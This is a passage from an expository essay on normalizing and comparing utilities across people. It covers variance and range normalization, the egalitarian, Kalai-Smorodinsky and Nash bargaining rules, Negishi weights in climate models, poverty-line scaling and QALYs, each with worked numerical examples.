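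Letting everybody use their own prior for their own utilities doesn't remove the problem. If Ann gives E 5% of the weight, her divisor is 0.82, rather than 0.43 if she gives it none. Fearing E therefore roughly halves her influence over the choice between A and B.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that disagreement about probabilities is already a problem for anyone who combines preferences. John Broome showed that if people's preferences are coherent but their probabilities differ, social preferences cannot both be coherent and respect unanimity. They conclude that we have to assume one set of probabilities anyway, and that variance normalization adds no further difficulty.

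This seems too quick. When the results of every option are certain, as they are for Ann, Ben and Cal, we can add utilities on a given scale without agreeing on any probabilities. But to make their current decision using broad variance normalization, the three must first agree on the probabilities of decisions they may never face.

### Current credence

Weighting options by how likely people now think they are, which might seem more natural, would make the scale change whenever they learned something. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal give E 1% of the weight and choose B. An inspector then proves that E is impossible, and A becomes the winner, although nobody has learned anything about A or B. If they pay to switch, they end up with A minus the cost, which is worse for all three than choosing A at the start.

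Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject current credence because of problems like this one, where a person can know in advance that her scale will change and that she will regret her choice. They add that their other arguments would still work for anyone who prefers current credence.

A fixed prior has the opposite drawback of keeping E in the scale after everyone knows that E cannot happen. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* finds this suspicious, because someone could rig the scale against a theory by including impossible outcomes that are extremely good or bad according to that theory but neutral according to its rivals. The commenter also sees an argument for a fixed prior. To be efficient before we know which outcomes are possible, a way of combining the utilities has to keep the same weights whatever we later learn. Otherwise, in some cases everyone will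 expect to do better under another plan.

People can reconcile the two considerations by settling on the measure before anyone knows whom it will favour. Ben could not then include E to weaken Ann. But people who first meet over an actual decision have had no earlier chance to agree on a measure.

### Utilities with infinite variance

The options on an infinite list cannot all have equal weight, because the weights could not add up to 1. Options further down the list have to receive less and less weight. Many unbounded theories then have a finite variance, as *Moral Uncertainty* notes, but some do not.

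Suppose the first option has half the weight, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so option *k* has weight 1/2ᵏ. If a person's utility for option *k* is *r*ᵏ, the mean of her squared utilities is

Σ (*r*²/2)ᵏ,

which is finite only if *r*² is less than 2. Her variance is therefore finite if each option is 1.4 times as good as the last, but infinite if it is 1.5 times as good. MD and MADAM need only a finite mean, so they can handle any *r* below 2.

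If a person's variance is infinite, no multiplier makes it equal to anyone else's. We could treat the multiplier as zero, but then someone who cares a great deal about rare options would have no influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord define a fair normalization as one that gives a finite value for every theory, so their voting-power result does not cover such cases.

A different measure could give her a finite variance, but someone else's could still be infinite. If a measure gives some weight to each of infinitely many options, any utility function that grows fast enough as the weights shrink has infinite variance.

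Even a finite variance can depend almost entirely on remote possibilities. When *r* is 1.4, the standard deviation is 6.6. Half the mean of the squared utilities comes from options beyond the 34th, which together have about one seventeen-billionth of the weight. Nobody's prior is precise about weights that small, so nobody could be confident of her divisor.

### Only efficient options

Another approach leaves out options that nobody has reason to propose. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other option or lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The Pareto frontier is the set of efficient options and lotteries.

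Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, divide each person's utilities by their range over this frontier. They want to measure how far an outcome falls short of the best one for society without assuming any prior way to compare people. Their measure is the average loss in normalized utility compared with the option that has the highest total. They prove that, apart from the choice of unit, it is the only measure that satisfies six axioms:

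1. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody is less inefficient.
2. It makes no difference who is who.
3. A lottery's inefficiency is the average inefficiency of its possible outcomes.
4. Removing options leaves the differences in inefficiency among the rest unchanged, provided that everyone's best option and worst efficient option stay equally good.
5. Putting several copies of the same society side by side leaves those differences unchanged.
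6. Some outcome has an inefficiency of zero.

The fourth axiom is a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Together, the axioms imply that adding or removing options that everyone could improve on has no effect. Ordinary range normalization lacks this property, and Gonczarowski and Segev note that Kenneth Arrow called it "extremely unsatisfactory" for that reason. With a rule that has the property, we also don't have to decide whether the reference set should include outcomes such as everyone's death, which some earlier proposals relied on.

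For Ann, Ben and Cal, the restriction excludes E, because D is better. It also excludes C, since B is as good for Ann and Ben and better for Cal. Ann's and Ben's ranges are still 1, but Cal's shrinks to 0.55, the distance from A to D. B wins with 1.91, against 1.82 for A and D.

B also wins if variance normalization is restricted in the same way, with equal weights on A, B and D, because Ann and Ben then have equal divisors. A won on the original list only because the list included C. C made Ben easier to satisfy, which lowered his weight, although nobody would have picked C over B.

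The frontier rule is still narrow, and it can cycle. If four people have R's preferences, three have S's and three have T's, both options in any pair are efficient, so everyone gets a range of 1 and the majority wins each time, as in the earlier proof. The fourth axiom does not prevent this, because removing any of the three options takes away somebody's favourite.

Restricting the set to efficient options can also make the scale depend on tiny differences. Suppose a new option, F, is worth 0 to Ann, −3 to Ben and 0.99 to Cal. F is inefficient because D is better, so it has no effect and B still wins. Raising F's value to Cal by 0.02, to 1.01, makes it his favourite and therefore efficient. Ben's range then grows from 1 to 4, which cuts his weight to a quarter, and A wins with 1.80, against 1.79 for D and 1.14 for B.

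## Equal-gains rules in bargaining

Bargaining theory does not require choosing a reference measure, because it compares every possible agreement with a single outcome, the disagreement point, which results if the parties fail to agree. An equal-gains rule picks the best agreement at which everyone gains equally over that point. Defining when two people's gains are equal is difficult.

John Nash set out the standard model of bargaining in 1950, and Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, surveys the rules that followed. A bargaining problem consists of the combinations of utilities that people can reach by agreeing, and the disagreement point, which is the combination they get if they don't agree. An agreement requires everyone's consent, so any one person can block it. The model assumes that people can agree on lotteries, that some agreement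 is better for everyone than disagreement, and that people can discard utility down to the disagreement level.

Suppose Nina and Omar own a plot of land and have three plans for it. If they cannot agree, the land stays empty, which is worth 0 to each of them.

| Plan | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Pond | 10 | 0 |
| Garden | 8 | 24 |
| Workshop | 0 | 40 |

Both prefer the garden to a coin toss between the pond and the workshop, which gives them 5 and 20 in expectation, so the coin toss is inefficient. The efficient agreements are the garden, lotteries between the garden and the pond, and lotteries between the garden and the workshop.

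### Three rules

The egalitarian rule, which Ehud Kalai characterized in 1977, gives everyone the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. Under this rule, Nina and Omar agree on a lottery with a 5/13 chance of the garden and an 8/13 chance of the pond. The lottery is worth 9.23 to each of them.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule (1975) gives everyone the same fraction of her best possible gain, which is the most she could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. Nina could gain at most 10 and Omar at most 40. A 5/6 chance of the garden and a 1/6 chance of the workshop gives them gains of 6.67 and 26.67, two-thirds of each person's maximum.

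The Nash rule maximizes the product of the gains. It selects the garden, where the product is 8 × 24 = 192, compared with 178 for the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery and 85 for the egalitarian one.

### Changing Omar's unit

If we divide Omar's utilities by 4, the three plans are worth 0, 6 and 10 to him, and his preferences stay the same.

| Rule | Agreement in the original units | Agreement after dividing by 4 |
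|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | pond 8/13, garden 5/13 | garden 5/6, workshop 1/6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | garden 5/6, workshop 1/6 | garden 5/6, workshop 1/6 |
| Nash | garden | garden |
| Largest sum | workshop | garden |

The egalitarian rule now gives the pond no chance. It compares Omar's gain with Nina's, so somebody must first establish that one unit of his utility is worth one unit of hers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule compares Omar's gain only with his own best gain, so the factor of 4 cancels. The Nash rule compares products of the two gains, and dividing every product by 4 leaves their order unchanged.

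After the change, Nina and Omar both have a best gain of 10, so the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree. In general, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is the egalitarian rule applied after we scale each person's best feasible gain to 1. This scaling is range normalization with the disagreement point in place of the worst option. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in machine learning to equalize the relative improvements that a model brings to different groups.

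Someone who accepts this scale still has to decide whether to equalize gains or add them. The garden is worth 0.8 to Nina and 0.6 to Omar, for a total of 1.4, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery totals 1.33. A utilitarian would therefore choose the garden, which the Nash rule also selects. According to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), the Nash rule tends to react more strongly when one party has a bargaining advantage. Here Nina has the advantage because the available compromise is closer to her favourite than to Omar's.

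The Nash rule also equalizes gains, but in units that it derives from the problem itself. If we divide Nina's utilities by 8 and Omar's by 24, the garden is worth 1 to each and no other agreement has a total above 2, so the garden both equalizes the gains and maximizes their sum. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) credits Harsanyi with the first proof that a two-person problem always has such a rescaling. It exists because a small move away from the Nash agreement changes the product of the gains by a proportion equal to the sum of the proportional changes in each gain. If that sum were positive for any such move, the product would not have been at its maximum.

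The Nash rule can thus serve as a normalization, with multipliers of 1/8 for Nina and 1/24 for Omar. Unlike in variance normalization, each person's multiplier depends on what the other person wants.

### The axioms behind each rule

Each rule is the only one that satisfies its own short list of axioms about efficiency, fairness between people in identical positions, units of utility, and changes in what is feasible.

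| Axiom | Egalitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency: no other agreement is better for someone and worse for nobody | weak form only | yes, for two people | yes |
| Symmetry: people in identical positions get the same | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance: changing a person's unit or zero does not change the agreement | zero only | yes | yes |
| Contraction independence: removing other options leaves the agreement in place | yes | no | yes |
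| Individual monotonicity: a new option cannot hurt a person if nobody else's best gain changes | yes | yes | no |
| Strong monotonicity: a new option cannot hurt anyone | yes | no | no |

Nash proved that efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence together imply his rule. Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity. The egalitarian rule follows from strong monotonicity, symmetry, invariance to changes of zero, and weak efficiency, which rules out an agreement only if another would make everyone better off. Roger Myerson (1981) and others have since derived it from other axioms.

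Nina and Omar's problem illustrates how Nash's proof works. Scale invariance lets us use units in which the garden is worth 1 to each of them and no agreement totals more than 2. If every pair of gains totalling 2 or less were feasible, Nina and Omar would be in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency would require a gain of 1 each. The garden is still available after we remove the pairs that are not actually feasible, so contraction independence requires them to choose it.

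The Kalai-Smorodinsky proof starts from a smaller set instead. We set each person's best gain to 1 and suppose that only the pond, the workshop, the lottery worth 2/3 to each, and mixtures of these are feasible. Symmetry and efficiency then require them to choose the lottery. Adding the garden back doesn't change either person's best gain, so neither can end up with less than 2/3. Every feasible agreement that gives one of them more than 2/3 gives the other less, so they still choose the lottery.

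Contraction independence is the bargaining version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and its critics deny that the removed options are always irrelevant. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (Thomson, 2022) notes that Nash expressed misgivings about it in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected that removing options may favour one party. If the pond becomes impossible, for example, Nina loses her favourite plan and Omar loses nothing he wanted. The Nash agreement is still the garden, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves the agreement towards Omar.

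### When the feasible set grows or shrinks

The next table gives Nina's gain followed by Omar's. The last row replaces the pond with a better version, worth 20 to Omar instead of 0.

| Options | Egalitarian | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three plans | 9.23, 9.23 | 6.67, 26.67 | 8, 24 |
| Pond withdrawn | 8, 8 | 5.71, 28.57 | 8, 24 |
| Pond improved for Omar | 10, 10 | 6.67, 26.67 | 10, 20 |

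Under the Nash rule, Omar's gain falls by 4 when the pond is improved for him. The improved pond has a product of 200, so it replaces the garden, which Omar preferred. This gives him a reason to hide the improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule prevents this loss because neither person's best gain has changed, but it does not prevent every loss of this kind. If Nina and Omar start with only the garden and the workshop and then discover the pond, Omar's gain under this rule falls from 28.57 to 26.67.

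Under the egalitarian rule, finding a new option never makes anyone worse off, because everyone's gain either rises by the same amount or stays the same. This helps when the parties have to find the options themselves, since neither has a reason to hide one.

Kalai also proposed an axiom called step-by-step negotiations, which requires that bargaining in stages give the same result as bargaining over everything at once. Suppose Nina and Omar first bargain over the pond and the workshop alone, and then treat the result as the disagreement point when someone suggests the garden. Under the egalitarian rule they reach 8 each and then 9.23 each, the same final result as if they had considered all three plans together. Under the Nash rule they reach (5, 20) and then (7.5, 25), whereas considering all three together gives (8, 24). Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule they reach (5, 20) and then (7,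 26), whereas considering all three together gives (6.67, 26.67). The person who controls the agenda can therefore influence the result under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, but not under the egalitarian rule.

Despite these advantages, the egalitarian rule can be wasteful. With the pond withdrawn, the garden would give Nina 8 and Omar 24, but the rule limits Omar to 8 without giving Nina any more. The result is even worse if they cannot discard utility. Every lottery over the garden and the workshop gives Omar at least three times Nina's gain, so their gains are equal only if they leave the land empty.

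An obvious repair is to maximize the smallest gain and break ties by the next smallest. Without the pond, this rule selects the garden, at 8 and 24. But adding the pond would lower Omar's gain from 24 to 9.23, so the repaired rule is no longer monotonic. Real bargainers seem unwilling to accept waste for the sake of equality. In the experiments reported in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018), pairs avoided equal earnings when another agreement was better for one person and no worse for the other. Many also chose an unequal split with a larger total over an efficient equal one.

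### Three or more people

With three people, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can be wasteful too. Suppose Pia joins the negotiation, and the only options are the pond and the workshop. Nina values the pond at 1, Omar values the workshop at 1, and Pia values either at 1. The Nash rule selects a coin toss, which gives Nina and Omar half of their best gain and Pia all of hers. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires equal fractions, so Pia would have to give up half of her gain, although this helps nobody.

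Another problem with the egalitarian rule is that the person with the least to gain limits how much everyone else can gain. If Pia valued each plan at only 0.1, Nina and Omar could gain no more than 0.1 each, even if a thousand other people in the group wanted the land used. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids this problem because Pia's small gain could still be a large fraction of the most she could gain.

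An arbitrator may think that maximizing the sum of utilities and equalizing gains are both reasonable, and so want to guarantee each person at least the smaller of the amounts the two rules would give her. Rachmilevitch proves that, for two people, the Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that always meets this guarantee and responds smoothly to small changes in the problem. If we replace the sum with an equal-loss rule, under which everyone falls equally far short of her best outcome, Kalai-Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant rule that qualifies. For three or more people, no scale-invariant rule meets the first guarantee, and an equal-loss agreement may not exist.

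### Unequal starting points

All three rules reward a strong fallback position. Suppose Omar could store timber on the empty land, so that disagreement is worth 16 to him and still 0 to Nina. The agreements become (8, 24) under the egalitarian rule, (5.03, 29.94) under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and (6, 28) under Nash. Omar gets more in every case, although the values of the three plans haven't changed. People who expect to bargain under such rules have a reason to spend effort improving their fallback or worsening the other person's. The disagreement point may also be hard to identify, as it is for ethical theories, which some philosophers treat as bargainers but which have no obvious disagreement point.

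Under the egalitarian rule, Omar begins 16 ahead of Nina and finishes 16 ahead. For this reason, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) remark in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* that one could argue for calling the rule libertarian instead of egalitarian. The result follows from the invariance axiom, which treats a change in someone's starting level like a shift in the zero point of their utility scale. If Omar's advantage is unjust, equal gains will not correct it. Equal final utilities of 9.23 each would, but Omar would refuse them because he gets 16 by walking away. Equalizing final utilities also requires comparing utility levels, whereas equalizing gains requires comparing only differences.

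Aversion to risk can also weaken someone's bargaining position. In an example from Kıbrıs, a country negotiating to join the European Union must agree with it on a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, and failure to agree is worth 0 to both. If their utilities are *t* and 1 − *t*, the egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules all give a tariff of 0.5. If the country is more averse to risk, with utility √*t*, the tariff falls to 0.33 under the Nash rule and 0.38 under the other two. Scale invariance does not prevent this, because greater risk aversion changes the shape of the country's utility function and not just its unit. A negotiator can therefore do better by pretending to be less averse to risk.

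Scale invariance is usually adopted because people cannot compare their units of utility. Rachmilevitch suggests that it can also be a principle of justice. When two people divide a cake, a scale-invariant rule makes each person's share independent of how intensely the other wants cake in general, so nobody gets a smaller share because she is easily satisfied. This is attractive when the cake is only a treat, but if one of the two is starving, the rule ignores her hunger, just as variance normalization ignored the dialysis patient's need.

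### Gauthier's relative concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a close relative of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his account, rational bargainers first claim as much as they could possibly get and then make concessions. A person's relative concession is

(best utility − agreed utility) / (best utility − disagreement utility).

Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With the garden, Nina gives up 20% of her best gain and Omar gives up 40% of his. With the lottery between the garden and the workshop, each gives up a third, so the rule ranks the lottery higher. For two people, the rule always selects the same outcome as Kalai-Smorodinsky. For three, the concessions need not be equal, so Pia can keep her full gain.

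Gauthier addressed the complaint about unequal starting points by adjusting the disagreement point. Anything a person has gained by making others worse off does not count towards her fallback, so threats and theft bring no advantage, although differences in talent or luck remain.

His critics doubted that rational people would measure concessions from their best outcome. Nina has no hope of getting the pond for certain, because it leaves Omar with nothing. The economist Frederik Zeuthen had earlier proposed a different measure, which compares what each person would lose by accepting the other's current offer with what she would lose if the talks failed. If Nina offers the garden and Omar offers the Kalai-Smorodinsky lottery, Nina would lose 1.33 of the 8 she is asking for, or 17%, by accepting Omar's offer. Omar would lose 2.67 of 26.67, or 10%, by accepting hers. Omar would lose the smaller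 share, so he should concede.

Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this principle leads to the Nash rule. Omar's proportional loss is smaller exactly when 24/26.67 is greater than 6.67/8. Cross-multiplying turns this into a comparison of two products, 24 × 8 = 192 and 6.67 × 26.67 ≈ 178. Gauthier himself switched to the Nash rule for a time.

Later work on bargaining games gave Nash's rule further support. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns making offers until one accepts. As they become more patient, the result approaches the Nash agreement. However, other games lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement, so which rule rational bargaining supports depends on the procedure the parties follow.

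*Fair Bargains* raises a difficulty for Kalai-Smorodinsky as a standard of fairness. The Suppes–Sen principle ignores who gets which gain, and rejects an outcome if another is then at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose Nina and Omar's units are comparable and their only plans are worth (10, 0) and (4, 8). The Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement is a lottery between the plans that gives them 6.25 and 5 on average. Another lottery gives them 5 and 6.67. One person gets 5 either way, and the other gets more in the second lottery, so the principle rejects the Kalai-Smorodinsky agreement. Someone who thinks the units cannot be compared can dismiss this objection, but then cannot claim that equal fractions are equal benefits.

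### Which compromises people endorse

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three proposals from a local health department. The proposals differed in how much they helped each of three equally large groups, measured in dollars saved, years of life, days of waiting or minutes of travel. In one scenario, one proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The first gives the larger sum of savings, and the second gives the larger product.

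Each version of the survey had 102 participants. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. Some participants also saw charts that showed the proposals as areas or volumes. Their answers matched the product in 67% to 76% of cases and the sum in 11% to 18%. The charts probably improved understanding, because when both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% chose it without charts, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

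A dislike of inequality does not fully explain the result. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for unequal outcomes. When this method and the Nash rule favoured different proposals, participants preferred the Nash proposal, whatever the size of the penalty. They also preferred it to the proposal that did most for the worst-off group, which counts against the egalitarian rule because the groups started from the same level. The study did not test Kalai-Smorodinsky. It gave every group's benefits in the same visible unit, so it provides no evidence about how to compare people whose units are unknown. The phrase "best compromise" may also prompt a different judgement from "best decision".

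Navarro and Veszteg gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. The 12 situations varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, how heavily a large output was taxed, and how many hens each person would get without an agreement. The most common agreement gave both people the same earnings, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules predicted the agreements poorly. The results supported efficiency, symmetry, contraction independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance.

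Some people accepted equal earnings even when they would have earned more by refusing to agree, but this became rare when it would have cost them 62% or more of their fallback. On average, agreements came closest to the "deal-me-out" rule, which picks the most equal division that leaves nobody below their fallback. Participants could see each other's earnings and used money as a common unit, which makes the rejection of scale invariance less surprising.

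A later experiment suggests why the two studies need not conflict. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked onlookers for the morally best way to split a fixed amount. When one party could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, or the parties could trade with somebody else instead, onlookers overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, they favoured the disadvantaged party. People therefore seem to accept the influence of the disagreement point when they see a situation as a bargain. A planner who divides public money among people who never chose to bargain is more like the donor, and cannot assume that they would accept that influence.

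## Scaling by the marginal value of a standard good

The bargainers in Paris and Tokyo compared their gains in money, and equal-marginal-value rules likewise use a good such as money as the unit of utility. To apply one, we choose a standard good, which economists call a numeraire, and a reference position, which specifies how much of the good and everything else a person has. We then divide each person's utilities by her marginal utility of the good at that position (the rate at which her utility rises as she gets more of it). A little more of the good then adds the same amount to everyone's scaled utility at the reference position.

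This divisor, unlike the one in variance normalization, doesn't depend on which options are available. Adding option E or listing A twice doesn't change Ann's marginal utility of money. But applying the rule requires knowing how Ann, Ben and Cal would each trade the options against the standard good, which their table doesn't show.

### When the reference position makes no difference

In the simplest case, a person's utility is quasilinear, meaning it is a constant times her money plus some function of everything else. An extra dollar then adds the same utility at every position, so we can ignore the reference position.

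When utilities are scaled by money, Posner and Weyl's park goes ahead even if its opponents have only $2 at stake on every issue. Variance and range normalization both rejected the park in that case. Scaling by money gives each opponent a weight of 2 and each supporter a weight of 100, so the park wins by 978,000, which is its net benefit in dollars.

But quasilinear utility is implausible when incomes differ widely. It implies that a person would value an extra dollar the same whether she were destitute or a millionaire.

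### Each person's own position or a common one

Suppose that Una has an income of $10,000, that Vic has $100,000, and that each has the utility function *a* ln(*c*), where *c* is income. The multiplier *a* is arbitrary and may differ between them. The marginal utility of a dollar is *a*/*c*, so dividing each utility function by it removes *a*. The result still depends on the income at which we calculate the marginal utility.

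| Reference position | Una's scaled utility | Vic's scaled utility | Extra dollar for Una | Extra dollar for Vic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | 10,000 ln(*c*) | 100,000 ln(*c*) | 1 | 1 |
| $20,000 for both | 20,000 ln(*c*) | 20,000 ln(*c*) | 2 | 0.2 |

Suppose a reform gives Una $100 and costs Vic $300. If we scale at each person's own income, the total falls by about 200. If we scale at $20,000, Una gains about 200 and Vic loses about 60, so the total rises by about 140.

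Scaling at people's own incomes also makes the existing distribution look ideal. If Una and Vic divide $110,000, the total is highest when she gets $10,000 and he gets $100,000, their current incomes. With a common reference position, the total is highest when each gets $55,000.

A dollar counts ten times as much for Una as for Vic whatever common reference income is used, but only because their utility functions have the same shape. Suppose instead that Vic is more averse to risk, with utility −*b*/*c*, so that his marginal utility is *b*/*c*². Una's dollar then counts 100 times as much as his if the reference income is $10,000, ten times as much if it is $100,000, and the same if it is $1 million. With a reference income of $2 million, Vic's dollar counts twice as much as hers, although he is ten times as rich.

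### Negishi weights in climate models

Several economic models of climate change, including William Nordhaus's RICE, scale each region's utility at the region's own level of consumption. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) describes how this method comes from a theorem that Takashi Negishi proved in 1960. According to the theorem, we can find the outcome of competitive markets by maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is inversely proportional to her marginal utility of consumption. The modellers also chose these weights to keep the models from recommending large transfers between regions, which they thought politically unrealistic, and to get one carbon price everywhere, because that cuts emissions at the lowest cost in money.

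These models do not need the weights to make utilities comparable. *Priority for the worse off and the social cost of carbon* describes the standard practice as using the same function of consumption for everyone, such as ln(*c*). A dollar is therefore worth ten times as much to Una as to Vic, and Negishi weights cancel the difference. *Negishi Welfare Weights in Integrated Assessment Models* objects that the weights "freeze the current distribution of income between world regions" and that most users of the models have never heard of the weights. Lang reports a related complaint that the models are inconsistent, because they treat a dollar as worth less to the rich when comparing generations but not when comparing regions.

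RICE also recalculates the weights in every period. According to *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, weights that change over time lead to inefficient policies and discount future consumption incorrectly in fast-growing countries.

To see how much the weights matter, Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and again with equal weights, allowing no transfers between regions in either run. With a single global carbon price, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, equal weights cut total emissions by 21%, with higher prices in rich regions and lower ones in poor regions.

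Equal weights could have lowered the carbon price instead, because the cost of cutting emissions hurts poor regions more, as climate damage does. Lang proves that equal weights raise a uniform carbon price if and only if poorer regions prefer a higher price than richer regions do. In RICE, Africa has the highest marginal damages and the fastest population growth, and its preferred price is more than twice that of the United States.

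Under some conditions, choosing the weights amounts to choosing a voting rule. According to a presentation of the same work by Lang (2026), this holds when damages rise in proportion to emissions and the marginal cost of cutting emissions climbs more steeply in poorer regions, in inverse proportion to their wealth. The Negishi price is then the wealth-weighted average of the regions' preferred prices, or "one dollar, one vote". If utility is also logarithmic and the regions have similar ratios of consumption to wealth, equal weights give roughly the population-weighted average. For example, suppose two regions have equal populations, but one is ten times as rich and prefers a price of $30, while the other prefers $85. The Negishi price is $35, and the equal-weight price is about $57.50.

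Modellers can defend Negishi weights as a way to predict what markets would do, which requires no claim about whose welfare matters more. But anyone who recommends the resulting carbon price does need such a claim. They might say that climate policy should leave global inequality to other policies. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that this principle does not select a single efficient policy, because climate change itself makes some regions poorer. The weights depend on whether regions have a right to pollute or a right to be free of pollution. We must therefore decide what a region is entitled to before we can scale at its own position.

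### Equal marginal utility at the poverty line

In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) divide each person's utilities by her marginal utility of consumption at a common reference position, for which they choose the poverty line.

Suppose the line is $20,000. Wes has logarithmic utility, and Xia, who is more averse to risk, has utility −1/*c*. Their scaled functions are 20,000 ln(*c*/20,000) for Wes and 20,000(1 − 20,000/*c*) for Xia, with constants chosen so that both are zero at the line.

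| Income | Extra dollar for Wes | Extra dollar for Xia | Wes's utility | Xia's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2 | 4 | −13,863 | −20,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 13,863 | 10,000 |

An extra dollar is worth more than 1 to anyone below the line and less than 1 to anyone above it, regardless of their attitude to risk. So moving money from someone above the line to someone below it raises the total, as long as neither crosses it.

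Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, within Harsanyi's framework and if people are never risk-loving, this is the only scale on which such transfers never make things worse. Suppose we doubled Xia's utilities, so that a dollar was worth 2 to her at the line. If we then took a dollar from Xia just above the line and gave it to Wes just below it, she would lose almost 2 and he would gain little more than 1.

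When people differ in their attitudes to risk, no scale can satisfy the simpler requirement that every transfer from a richer person to a poorer one be an improvement. If Wes has $41,000 and Xia has $39,000, a dollar is worth 0.49 to him and 0.26 to her, so a transfer from Wes to Xia lowers total utility.

A second argument concerns societies whose membership can change. Fleurbaey and Zuber assume a critical level of consumption such that, if everyone in a society is at that level, adding another person at the same level makes the society neither better nor worse. They also assume that when a society faces a given risk, shared equally, replacing one member with somebody more averse to risk doesn't make it better off. It follows that everyone must have zero utility and the same marginal utility at the critical level. If Xia's utility curve were steeper than Wes's there, she would be better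 off than he is at slightly higher incomes, and if it were flatter, she would be better off at slightly lower ones. This argument doesn't require people to be averse to risk, and it makes the poverty line the same as the critical level.

The scale is closely related to range normalization. If we set everyone's utility at 0 and 1 for two incomes very close to the poverty line, we get almost the same multipliers. Setting 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest possible incomes has odder results, because a more risk-averse person then has higher utility at every income in between, so adding her to the population is always better than adding someone less risk-averse. Incomes also have no obvious maximum.

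The two scales can lead to very different divisions of money. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that range normalization may give nearly everything to one person, whereas under their rule nobody rises above the poverty line while anyone is below it. If Wes and Xia share $80,000, the rule gives Wes $48,769 and Xia $31,231. If they share only $20,000, Wes gets $7,639 and Xia gets $12,361.

### A year in full health

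Health economics has a standard good other than money, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), and health services often compare treatments by the QALYs they provide. As *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains, a year in perfect health is worth 1, being dead is worth 0, and most other states fall between them.

Researchers often find the values of other states by asking members of the public to trade length of life against health. Someone who is indifferent between ten years with moderate pain and six in full health gives moderate pain a value of 0.6. Researchers then average the answers. The model assumes that utility is proportional to the time spent in a state, so an extra year in full health is worth the same however many years a person already has. A year in full health thus has the same role as a dollar in quasilinear utility.

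Schneider and van Hout (2019), in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, interpret the common unit as a principle of fairness rather than as a claim that everybody enjoys full health equally. They argue that the principle fails because it gives the most influence to people who would sacrifice the most life for better health. Suppose one respondent would give up 10% of her remaining time to avoid poor mobility and 5% to avoid pain, while another would give up 40% and 80% respectively. It would take eight people like the first to balance the second. People who refuse to give up any time value every state at 1, so their answers don't affect which states count as worse.

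*What if 0 is not equal to 0?* (Jakubczyk, 2022) gives an example that includes death in the comparison. Rachel thinks the worst health state is twice as bad as being dead, so she values it at −1. Ross thinks being dead is twice as bad as the same state, so he values it at 0.5. Their views are mirror images, but the average is −0.25, which makes the state worse than death. The average follows Rachel's ranking because a year in full health is worth less to her, compared with everything else at stake, than to Ross.

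Jakubczyk's remedy is to divide each person's losses by that person's largest loss. Rachel's losses become 1 for the worst state and 0.5 for death, and Ross's become 0.5 and 1, so society counts the worst state and death as equally bad. In Polish survey data, this raised the value of the worst state from −0.41 to −0.25. Schneider and van Hout also equalize ranges, but they leave death out at first and compare only health states.

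Both remedies are forms of range normalization, so adding an even worse health state to the questionnaire would reduce Rachel's influence over the values of all the other states. Using the full-health year as the anchor avoids this problem. Other anchors are possible, since *Drop Dead* argues that theories of measurement and utility do not require death to have a fixed value.

### Virtual commodities

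Caradonna and Raines ask when people's preferences permit a common unit. They generalize the standard good to a virtual commodity, which is a rule for changing a social state by any amount *t*. Adding zero units must change nothing, and adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5. A utility function is measured in units of the commodity if adding *t* units always raises it by *t*.

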